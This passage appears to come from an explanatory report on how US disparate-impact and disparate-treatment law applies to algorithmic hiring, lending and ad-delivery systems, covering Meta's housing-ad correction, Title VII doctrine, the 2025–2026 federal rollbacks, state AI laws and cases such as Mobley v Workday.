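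Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, for products such as hair care and golf, and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly small even without the system. The change in racial variance was large, but the researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the average of the corrected advertisements, so the correction may be somewhat less exact than it appears.

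The corrected advertisements each reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a given number of people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product advertisement, which the software would otherwise have shown mainly to Black women, both of the groups compared saw the advertisement less. The settlement allows this kind of levelling down. It also measures equality by views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal.

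Another weakness is that every advertisement counts equally towards the targets, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues calculated from data on political advertisements that Meta could exempt 79% of all views by leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements. They had no evidence that Meta does this, and their own small campaigns could not have revealed it. They proposed splitting the budget between separate audiences instead, which in their tests reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

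Meta had volunteered to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, 55 to 60% of its views went to Black users, compared with 43 to 44% under the housing label and 60 to 65% with no correction. The correction was much weaker where no court had set a target. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that the system also does not account for other protected characteristics, such as disability and national origin.

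The court's oversight ran until 27 June 2026, the date given in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. *Into the Unknown* (May 2026) describes the system as still operating and as covering age too. The settlement bound Meta only for its term, so unless the parties extended it, Meta can now decide whether to keep the system and how strictly to run it.

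### When the repair uses race

Most of these repairs use race or sex at some point, which can itself be disparate treatment. Separate cut-offs are the clearest case. Since 1991 a federal statute has forbidden US employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. Fair-lending law also generally bars using race as a variable in a credit model. The harder cases are repairs that use race to design a model but not to score anyone.

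The leading decision, *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), concerned written and oral exams for promotion in New Haven's fire department. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to either rank on offer. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

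Dissenting in *Ricci*, Justice Ginsburg argued that an employer who drops a doubtful test to comply with the law does not discriminate by race, and that nobody had yet earned a right to promotion. Justice Scalia agreed with the majority but also asked whether disparate impact law is constitutional. Kim and Eisler note that the Justice Department drew on *Ricci* in a June 2026 opinion against disparate impact claims.

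How *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) applies to algorithms depends largely on why New Haven was wrong to discard the results of a firefighter promotion exam. Richard Primus's *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010) sets out competing readings. On a broad reading, the city was wrong to act with a racial result in mind, which would also condemn a lender that picks one of two equally accurate models because it approves more Black applicants. On a narrower reading, the city was wrong to take a result away from identifiable people who had studied for the exam and passed it. That reading would not condemn a lender that chooses a model before anyone applies, because the choice takes nothing away from any applicant.

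In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues inferred from *Ricci* that a company should build fairness into a model from the start, because correcting it after an audit could be unlawful. Pauline Kim disagreed. She pointed out that an employer who changes a model for future applicants does not cancel anyone's results, and that the Court had allowed employers to consider race when designing a test to be fair to everyone. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she argued that removing a feature that unfairly holds back Black applicants isn't a racial preference, because those who gained from the flaw had no right to that advantage.

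Deborah Hellman defends some uses that go further. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she distinguishes between using race as evidence of how a person will behave and using it to decide which other facts are good evidence about that person. For instance, frequent changes of address might predict missed payments in one group but not in another. Hellman argues that the law sometimes allows a model to take such differences into account. Her proposal is legally riskier than Kim's, since two people with the same record could get different scores because of their race.

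According to Chien and colleagues, some scholars regard race-aware systems as disparate treatment, while others, including Kim and Hellman, accept them with safeguards. Kim's distinction fits *Ricci* well and would protect searching among models, choosing a better label and probably applying a limit only in training. But she and Hellman wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and a court that takes the broad reading of *Ricci* could reject even a search among models.

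Keeping race out of the scoring formula may not satisfy such a court either. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about Meta's system, which sets bids without using recorded traits but, when it works as intended, has the same effect as if it used them. The government had demanded the system as a remedy for discrimination. Because Meta agreed to it, the court never had to decide whether the system itself discriminated.

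## How a discrimination claim works under US law

A person who sues over a biased model in the United States must prove disparate treatment or disparate impact, and most learned biases fit only the second.

### When a learned bias counts as intent

Few employers admit to discriminating, so claimants usually prove intent indirectly. Under *McDonnell Douglas v Green* (1973), a rejected applicant first shows that they were qualified and that the employer kept looking for someone else. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant tries to prove that it is a pretext. An employer that used a model can truthfully reply that the applicant's score was too low. The score may reflect the prejudice of managers who labelled the training data years earlier, but the recruiter who relied on it may not have known about that.

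In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst concluded that disparate treatment mainly covers models that take the protected characteristic as an input, and *masking*, in which someone uses a model to hide their intent to exclude a group.

Accuracy does not excuse disparate treatment. Los Angeles's water and power department took about 15% more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women on average live longer. The Supreme Court held in *Los Angeles v Manhart* (1978) that this was sex discrimination even though the generalisation was true. A hiring model that used sex as a feature would face the same objection, however accurate its predictions were.

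To prove masking, a claimant would need evidence of why somebody chose a feature, a label or a cut-off, such as emails or records of rejected versions. Proof that the person knew about the discriminatory effect is not enough. In *Personnel Administrator v Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld Massachusetts's preference for veterans in public jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The challenger had to show that the legislature acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts draw the same distinction in employment cases. If an employer learns of a disparity from an audit and keeps the model for its accuracy, that alone does not prove intent.

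The Supreme Court has not decided whether an employer is liable for discrimination when a language model it uses rejects an applicant because of a name. In *Bostock v Clayton County* (2020), the Court held that an employer discriminates because of sex if it would have decided differently about the same employee of another sex. A paired test measures almost exactly that, but the employers in *Bostock* knew what they were relying on. The applicant can argue that the employer handed the decision to software that used race, and should answer for it as it would for a manager. The employer can reply that no person acted because of race.

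### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The doctrine began with a case against Duke Power, a North Carolina company that had confined its Black workers to its lowest-paid department. The company required a high-school diploma for the better jobs, and it added two general aptitude tests on the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect in 1965. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school. White workers without diplomas were already doing the better jobs satisfactorily.

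The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously against the company, because neither of its requirements was significantly related to doing the job. The Court read liability for disparate impact into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, although Title VII did not then mention it.

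In *Wards Cove v Atonio* (1989), a case about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, the Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win by leaving the burden of persuasion with the workers even after the employer had offered a business reason. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The claimant must prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with a smaller disparity.

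An invented call centre illustrates each step. Its model assesses 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and selects 500 of the white applicants and 350 of the Black applicants for interview. One of the model's features is the length of the applicant's commute.

### A practice that causes the disparity

The selection rates are 50% and 35%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. A claimant can normally get such figures from the employer or its vendor only through *discovery*, the exchange of evidence that follows if a judge lets the complaint proceed. When filed, the complaint may be based on little more than the claimant's own rejections.

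A claimant must identify the hiring practice that caused a disparity, not just show a general imbalance in the workforce. The Supreme Court required this of the workers in *Wards Cove*, who had compared mostly non-white cannery jobs with mostly white jobs elsewhere in the company. A model makes this easier if the claimant can get its results, because comparing the people it screened with those who passed shows the disparity at that step. In *Connecticut v Teal*, the state's written exam counted as a practice in its own right, and the claimants did not have to trace the disparity to individual questions.

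An employer may still insist that the claimant identify the feature at fault. An expert can rerun the call centre's model without the commute feature and see how far the gap falls. But if a hundred weak proxies together produce the gap, removing any one of them will change little. Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The ease of rerunning a model could make this harder to show, because an employer can argue that software, unlike a manager's judgement, can be separated into parts.

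### Business necessity

The employer now has to produce evidence and persuade the court. It usually offers a *validation study*, which tests whether a selection method measures something important to the job. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, describes the three kinds of validity in the 1978 guidelines. *Criterion* validity means scores correlate with important parts of work behaviour. *Content* validity means the test resembles important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist. *Construct* validity means the test measures a trait the job requires, such as patience.

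Machine-learning models are well suited to the first kind. Suppose the call centre trained its model to predict who will stay for a year, and 70% of high-scoring hires do, compared with 50% of low-scoring people hired before it had the model. It can present that difference as proof that the score is job-related. An employer that has only hired people with high scores can't make this comparison. An employer that rents its model may have to rely on the vendor's study of other companies' workers, but it still bears the burden of proof.

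The quality of the label matters too. In *Albemarle Paper v Moody* (1975), a company had validated its tests against supervisors' rankings of their staff. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because the supervisors had used a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they were ranking. A claimant could raise the same objection to a model trained on managers' ratings.

### If the model predicts its target

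Barocas and Selbst thought that this step would defeat many claims. A model is trained to predict a target, such as how long a worker stays, so if it works and the target is related to the job, the employer already has the correlation it needs. The model will pass even if its features predict the target partly because of past discrimination or because they stand in for race. If the labels are biased, the claimant could challenge the validation study, but would first have to find the fault.

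Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that showing a correlation between a model's scores and good work proves little, because the model was built to find correlations. She would require the employer to show that the model's data are accurate, representative and free of bias that undermines the result. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich went further in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017) and proposed requiring the employer to explain why the scores correlate with good work. Under their proposal, an employer would lose if it could not rule out that its model worked by inferring race from other data.

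*Albemarle* supports Kim's demand for sound data. Grimmelmann and Westreich's proposal has less legal support, since the statute does not require a causal explanation and courts have long accepted correlations. The objection is therefore weak for a model like the hospital software that predicted cost, because a court could find that cost was the wrong target. It is much stronger for a model that accurately predicts a proper target by using real differences between groups. In that case, the claimant's best chance of winning is at the next step.

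### A less discriminatory alternative

Suppose the claimant's expert retrains the call centre's model without using commute as an input. The new version passes 440 white and 410 Black applicants to interview, the same total of 850 as before, and the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.70 to 0.93. The expert estimates that 69% of its hires would stay for a year, compared with 70% under the original model.

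The expert can do this only with the employer's data and model. The claimant must also show that the employer "refuses" the alternative. Barocas and Selbst asked whether an employer can refuse a model it has never heard of. A claimant could answer by proposing the alternative during the lawsuit, but the statute does not make clear whether that is early enough.

The other difficulty is that the alternative model is one percentage point less accurate. Under *Albemarle*, an alternative test had to also serve the employer's legitimate interest in good workers, and a model with 69% accuracy might well do so. *Wards Cove* required the alternative to be equally effective, taking cost into account. In 1991, Congress told courts to follow the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. That favours the easier *Albemarle* standard, although four justices had already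 used the stricter wording in 1988. Because many models have similar accuracy, the meaning of "equally effective" may decide more cases about algorithms than it did about written exams.

### Which laws reach effects alone

Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related and necessary.

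In *Smith v City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed workers aged 40 and over to bring disparate impact claims, but on different terms. The employer need only prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant cannot win by showing that the employer had a better alternative. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring these claims, which leaves a serious gap in a law that might otherwise apply to résumé software.

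The leading housing case is *Texas Department of Housing v Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A charity that helped Black families rent homes in the Dallas suburbs complained that the state gave developers too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows claims based on effects. It relied partly on the Act's wording, which forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and partly on Congress's 1988 amendments, which did not reject the lower courts' acceptance of such claims.

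The majority also set limits. A statistical disparity alone is not enough, the defendant must be allowed to explain its policy, and the claimant must meet a "robust causality requirement". When the case went back to the trial court, the court ruled against the charity, finding that it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity. Claims against a landlord's screening model face the same requirement, though a single model with a fixed cut-off is easier to identify as a specific policy than years of officials' decisions.

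The law is least certain on credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate but does not mention effects. For decades its main regulation, Regulation B, recognised an effects test modelled on *Griggs*, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the statute supports such a test. Mortgage applicants can use the Fair Housing Act, which covers home financing, but people who apply for a car loan or a credit card cannot.

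### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order also directed them to "deprioritize enforcement" of the laws and rules that include such liability, according to ABA Banking Journal. That September, the EEOC decided to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported.

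Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination on grounds of race, colour or national origin by organisations that receive federal money, including many hospitals, universities, police forces and benefit offices. In *Alexander v Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private claimants could sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still use their own regulations to pursue practices with an unjustified disparate impact. The first large change to the regulations came on 10 December 2025, when the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules.

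Other departments followed. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the Transportation Department's decision in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the Education Department's in July. Because *Sandoval* had already barred private suits over disparate impact under Title VI, each repeal removes the only remaining way to use that law to challenge unintentional bias by a body the department funds.

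The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for most consumer lending, changed Regulation B on 22 April 2026. The new rule states that the credit statute imposes no disparate impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts lending programmes that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups (Mayer Brown, 2026).

The CFPB's argument is mainly textual. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the bureau points out that the statute lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other laws, and that the original regulation rested on legislative history. Two non-profit groups and two fair-lending consultancies sued on 27 May. Their complaint calls the rule "a drastic turn, without justification", according to Good Morning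 America's *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing federal rule*. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also challenge the appointment of the bureau's acting director.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and it took effect on 21 July. The judge is allowing written arguments until 12 January 2027, so the new rule still applied to lenders at the start of December. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

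The government has moved more slowly in housing. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact rule and leaving the standards to the courts. A supplementary proposal published on 10 August (HUD, 2026) would also remove the provisions on discriminatory effects from HUD's Title VI regulations. Neither proposal was final by early December 2026. Insurers had challenged an earlier version of the housing rule, which a federal district court upheld in September 2023. Their appeal was still pending in December 2025, when HUD told the appeals court that it planned to reconsider the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026).

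### Three corrections to Title VII

On 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on employment. The Office accepts that Title VII includes disparate impact but calls the EEOC's reading of it unconstitutional. The opinion's three "corrections" would change each step of a claim.

To prove business necessity, the employer would have to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and most other selection methods are job-related. The call centre would hardly need to present its figures on who stays for a year.

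In the first complaint, before discovery, the claimant would have to identify the practice and offer facts showing that it causes the disparity. This is hardest for applicants who cannot tell which program rejected them.

The claimant would have to prove that any proposed alternative is equally effective, including in cost. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's view prevails. The call centre could therefore reject the fairer model because of the one percentage point.

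The first correction would make Barocas and Selbst's objection almost irrelevant, because an employer could win without proving that its model predicts anything very well. In the opinion, the Office also condemns the 1978 guidelines for demanding too much proof. It counts between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation in them, depending on the kind of validation study.

The EEOC has acted on this view. It voted in October to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The federal personnel office had dropped the 1978 guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. On 8 December, the EEOC voted to rescind its selection standards.

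### The constitutional argument

The Office starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure private companies into doing so. Nearly every job requirement has some disparate impact on one group or another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to watch the racial results of its hiring and adjust its methods until the results balance. The Office treats New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam as an example of that pressure.

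To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office reads disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer would be liable only if the circumstances made intentional discrimination likely, for example because it refused an alternative that would have cost it nothing. The Office borrows this approach from *Louisiana v Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Under this test, an employer would largely avoid liability for a bias that its model learned without anyone's knowledge, unless it kept the model after someone had offered it an equally good one.

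The main objection to this reading is *Griggs* itself, where the employer, Duke Power, lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that the company's history of segregation at least created a serious risk of discriminatory intent. That is fair, but the Supreme Court said Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply their motivation.

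The corrections are also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act. The Act requires the employer to prove business necessity, so a presumption in the employer's favour reverses much of that burden. Congress said it was codifying the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve the employer's goals "in a significant way", which means more than convenience. The opinion also does not discuss the Act's provision on processes whose parts cannot be separated, though that provision may matter most for complex models.

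Defenders of disparate impact also dispute that the law pushes employers towards quotas. An employer is not liable for a disparity it can justify, and it can drop an unjustified requirement for everyone without treating any applicant differently by race. *Inclusive Communities* partly supports both sides. The majority warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions, but it upheld liability without intent. It also wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not invalidate an effort to solve a problem by race-neutral means.

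The government is right that the pressure exists, since a company that searches for a less discriminatory model deliberately compares results by race. But this falls far short of justifying a requirement of likely intent, and *Ricci* expressly left the constitutional question open. *Callais* makes it more likely that the present Supreme Court would adopt such a requirement, though that case concerned electoral maps and a different statute.

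### Who is bound by the changes

An executive order binds federal agencies, and the executive branch normally treats opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel as binding, but neither can amend a statute. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) therefore advises employers that the June opinion does not bind courts. A rejected applicant must still file a complaint with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but can sue even if the agency declines to help.

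Repealing a regulation has different effects in different fields. The EEOC's guidelines only interpreted Title VII, so the disparate impact claim in employment survives without them, though employers lose familiar guidance on how to defend a test. The housing claim rests on a Supreme Court decision, so Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, tells landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes a plan to leave the standards to judges without abolishing the claim.

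Regulation B matters more, because no Supreme Court decision supports the credit claim. A borrower can still argue that the statute itself covers effects, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But the statute protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates it. A lender could raise that defence for loans it refuses while the case is pending.

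| Field | Basis for a claim on effects | Can a private person bring one? | Federal rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1991 Act | Yes | EEOC voted to rescind its selection standards |
| Age at work | *Smith* (2005) | Employees; two appeals courts exclude applicants | Not addressed by the June opinion |
| Housing and mortgages | *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | Yes | Repeal proposed, not final |
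| Other credit | Disputed | Uncertain | Regulation B denies liability |
| Federally funded bodies | Agency rules only | No, since 2001 | Removed by several departments |

Claimants mainly lose the benefit of agency investigations. An agency can demand the records of every applicant, which few individuals can afford to do through a lawsuit. Some states have said they will fill part of the gap. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a plaintiff in the credit case, welcomed guidance that 14 state attorneys general issued on 17 September. According to NFHA (2026), the attorneys general affirmed that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

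### State law

States can forbid unjustified effects under their own statutes, whatever federal agencies do. Their approaches to algorithms differ a good deal.

California's employment rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to software that makes or assists decisions about applicants and staff, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to look for bias they might otherwise prefer to ignore. The rules also treat some vendors as the employer's agents.

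An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions, and bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer that uses zip codes to estimate commuting time might argue that they are not a proxy for race, so the ban does not settle the dispute over what makes a feature a proxy.

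In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a rule setting out how disparate-impact claims work under its Law Against Discrimination. The rule covers employment, housing, credit and public services. A car-loan applicant there can bring a disparate-impact claim under state law even if the federal credit statute does not allow one.

Amendments to Connecticut's privacy law, in force since 1 July 2026, widen people's right to opt out of profiling used for important automated decisions. In some cases, they also let people question the result and learn the reasons for it. These rights could give a rejected tenant evidence that is otherwise hard to get, but the law does not cover people in their role as job applicants or employees.

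Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone furthest, requiring vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and deployers to conduct annual impact assessments. The state postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the Act also faced a federal lawsuit, and the attorney general had promised not to enforce it while its replacement was pending.

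Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses instead on telling people about automated decisions and keeping records of them, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delayed it. Neither version therefore applied to anyone in December 2026. Only the attorney general will be able to enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A rejected applicant who wants to sue over a biased model will have to use Colorado's older discrimination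 statutes or federal law.

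## What US courts and regulators have decided

As of December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled, after hearing the evidence, that a machine-learning model's disparate impact was illegal. Judges have let several such claims proceed, and some companies have paid to settle lawsuits or investigations. The table lists the main cases by how far they got.

| Case | What the software did | Legal ground | Stage reached |
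|---|---|---|---|
| *Huskey v State Farm* | Allegedly picked insurance claims for extra checks | Housing, disparate impact | May proceed (2023) |
| *Oliver v Navy Federal* | Helped decide on mortgages | Housing and credit, disparate impact | May proceed (2024) |
| *Mobley v Workday* | Matched applicants with jobs | Employment, disparate impact | Hearing on group claims in March 2027 |
| *EEOC v iTutorGroup* | Rejected applicants above set ages | Age, disparate treatment | Settled (2023) |
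| Federal Trade Commission and Rite Aid | Matched shoppers' faces with suspects | Unfair business practices | Agreed order (2023) |
| *Louis v SafeRent* | Scored would-be tenants | Housing, disparate impact | Settled (2024) |
| Massachusetts and Earnest | Assessed applicants for student loans | Consumer protection and fair lending | Settled (2025) |
| *State v Loomis* | Scored a defendant's risk of reoffending | Due process | Score allowed (2016) |
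| *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v CoreLogic* | Filtered tenants' criminal records | Housing, disparate impact | Company won on discrimination (2023) |
| *American Council of Learned Societies v NEH* | Labelled research grants | US Constitution | Government lost (2026) |

### Claims that survived an early challenge

Job applicants are suing the hiring-software company Eightfold AI for allegedly compiling reports on them without their knowledge or consent. They say it used unverified outside sources to rank people by their "likelihood of success" (HR Dive, 2026). These allegations are untested. The complaint is more about secrecy and accuracy than bias, but if it succeeds, applicants may find it easier to see the scores that a discrimination claim depends on.

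The defendant usually responds by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, arguing that the claim would fail even if every allegation were true. The lawyer Heather Bussing calls this motion "a legal 'So what?'" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. A claimant who defeats the motion has not yet proved the allegations, but can move on to discovery.

In *Huskey v State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois allege that the insurer's fraud-detection software subjects Black customers' claims to more checks and longer delays. They could not see the software, so their lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black customers reported more paperwork and more contact with the company before it paid. In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed two of their theories under the Fair Housing Act but kept a third, about unequal terms and services.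 The homeowners still have to prove that an algorithm caused the differences in treatment, which the survey cannot show.

*Oliver v Navy Federal* grew out of a CNN analysis of mortgage data, which found that in 2022 the credit union approved more than 75% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans but fewer than 50% of Black applicants. Navy Federal replied that the public data left out credit scores, available cash and customers' history with it. In May 2024 the judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim proceed. The judge did not require the borrowers to identify which part of the partly automated underwriting was at fault, because they could not be expected to know the details of a confidential process before discovery. The same ruling struck out their attempt to sue as a class, so the size of the approval gap was not enough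 to establish that their cases were alike.

### Workday as the employer's agent

*Mobley v Workday* has produced more rulings than any other US case on hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in February 2023 after the rejections described earlier. The plaintiffs say his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a report by Columbus' BIN 1230 based on Reuters.

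Federal employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday only supplied software to the companies that had jobs to offer Mobley. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let him rewrite it. In July 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the statutes define an employer to include its agents. She rejected the claim of intentional discrimination, but the disparate impact claim remained. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had backed Mobley. The agency later stopped pursuing such complaints itself.

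Under the agent theory, a vendor's liability depends on which tasks employers delegate to it. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers delegated a traditional part of hiring, including the rejection of applicants, to Workday's tools. Lin contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet so that it can refuse to interview the older ones. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet only applies the employer's rule. If Mobley's allegations are true, Workday's software takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants over others.

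Without this, the vendor and the employer could both avoid liability for a bias the model learned. The vendor could say that it hired nobody, and the employer could say that it knew nothing about the model.

### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she included anyone of that age who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must show that

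- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application,
- the result was not a recommendation to hire, and
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" result could count as a denied recommendation. She left the two sides to work out which of the other results should also count.

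Workday objected that many applicants were not qualified for the jobs they sought. Lin replied that the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the software changed need not show that they would have been hired. Their qualifications could still affect any claim for money. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, possibly from hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not accept the number of people allegedly discriminated against as a reason not to notify them.

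Her order's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs invite others to join the case. At that stage a judge requires little more than plausible allegations, and the defendant can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined.

### The rulings of 2026

In January, a week before their request for a class action was due, the plaintiffs asked for another six months to file it. Lin said the evidence suggested that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's running history of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

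On 6 March Judge Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Workday had cited two contrary appeals court rulings, neither binding in California, and Congress's failure to pass amendments that would have expressly covered applicants. Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments about failed amendments. She was also persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the statute covers applicants, though courts no longer have to defer to it. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, could still reject the whole age claim years later.

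Two other parts of the complaint failed in March but returned in amended form. One concerned a plaintiff with asthma who had survived cancer. Lin found no facts to suggest how Workday's products could discriminate because of those conditions, and Bussing doubted that a screening tool could detect them. The plaintiffs then alleged that the software could use gaps in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" as proxies for illness. On 22 June Lin let that claim proceed, without finding that the software infers anyone's health. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday mainly argued that Lin had not permitted a new proxy theory, and that she disagreed.

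Lin also revived claims under California's employment discrimination law by people who lived and sought work outside the state. The amended complaint stated that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its California headquarters. Lin held that this was enough, because Californian law can apply to wrongdoing inside the state even if the victim lives elsewhere. She also relied on *Raines v US Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that a business acting for an employer can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination. The plaintiffs may therefore not need to prove that each of Workday's customers broke the law. Lin struck out a claim by an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

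After the ruling, Workday told Reuters in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it does not answer a claim about effects, because the model could still use proxies for those traits.

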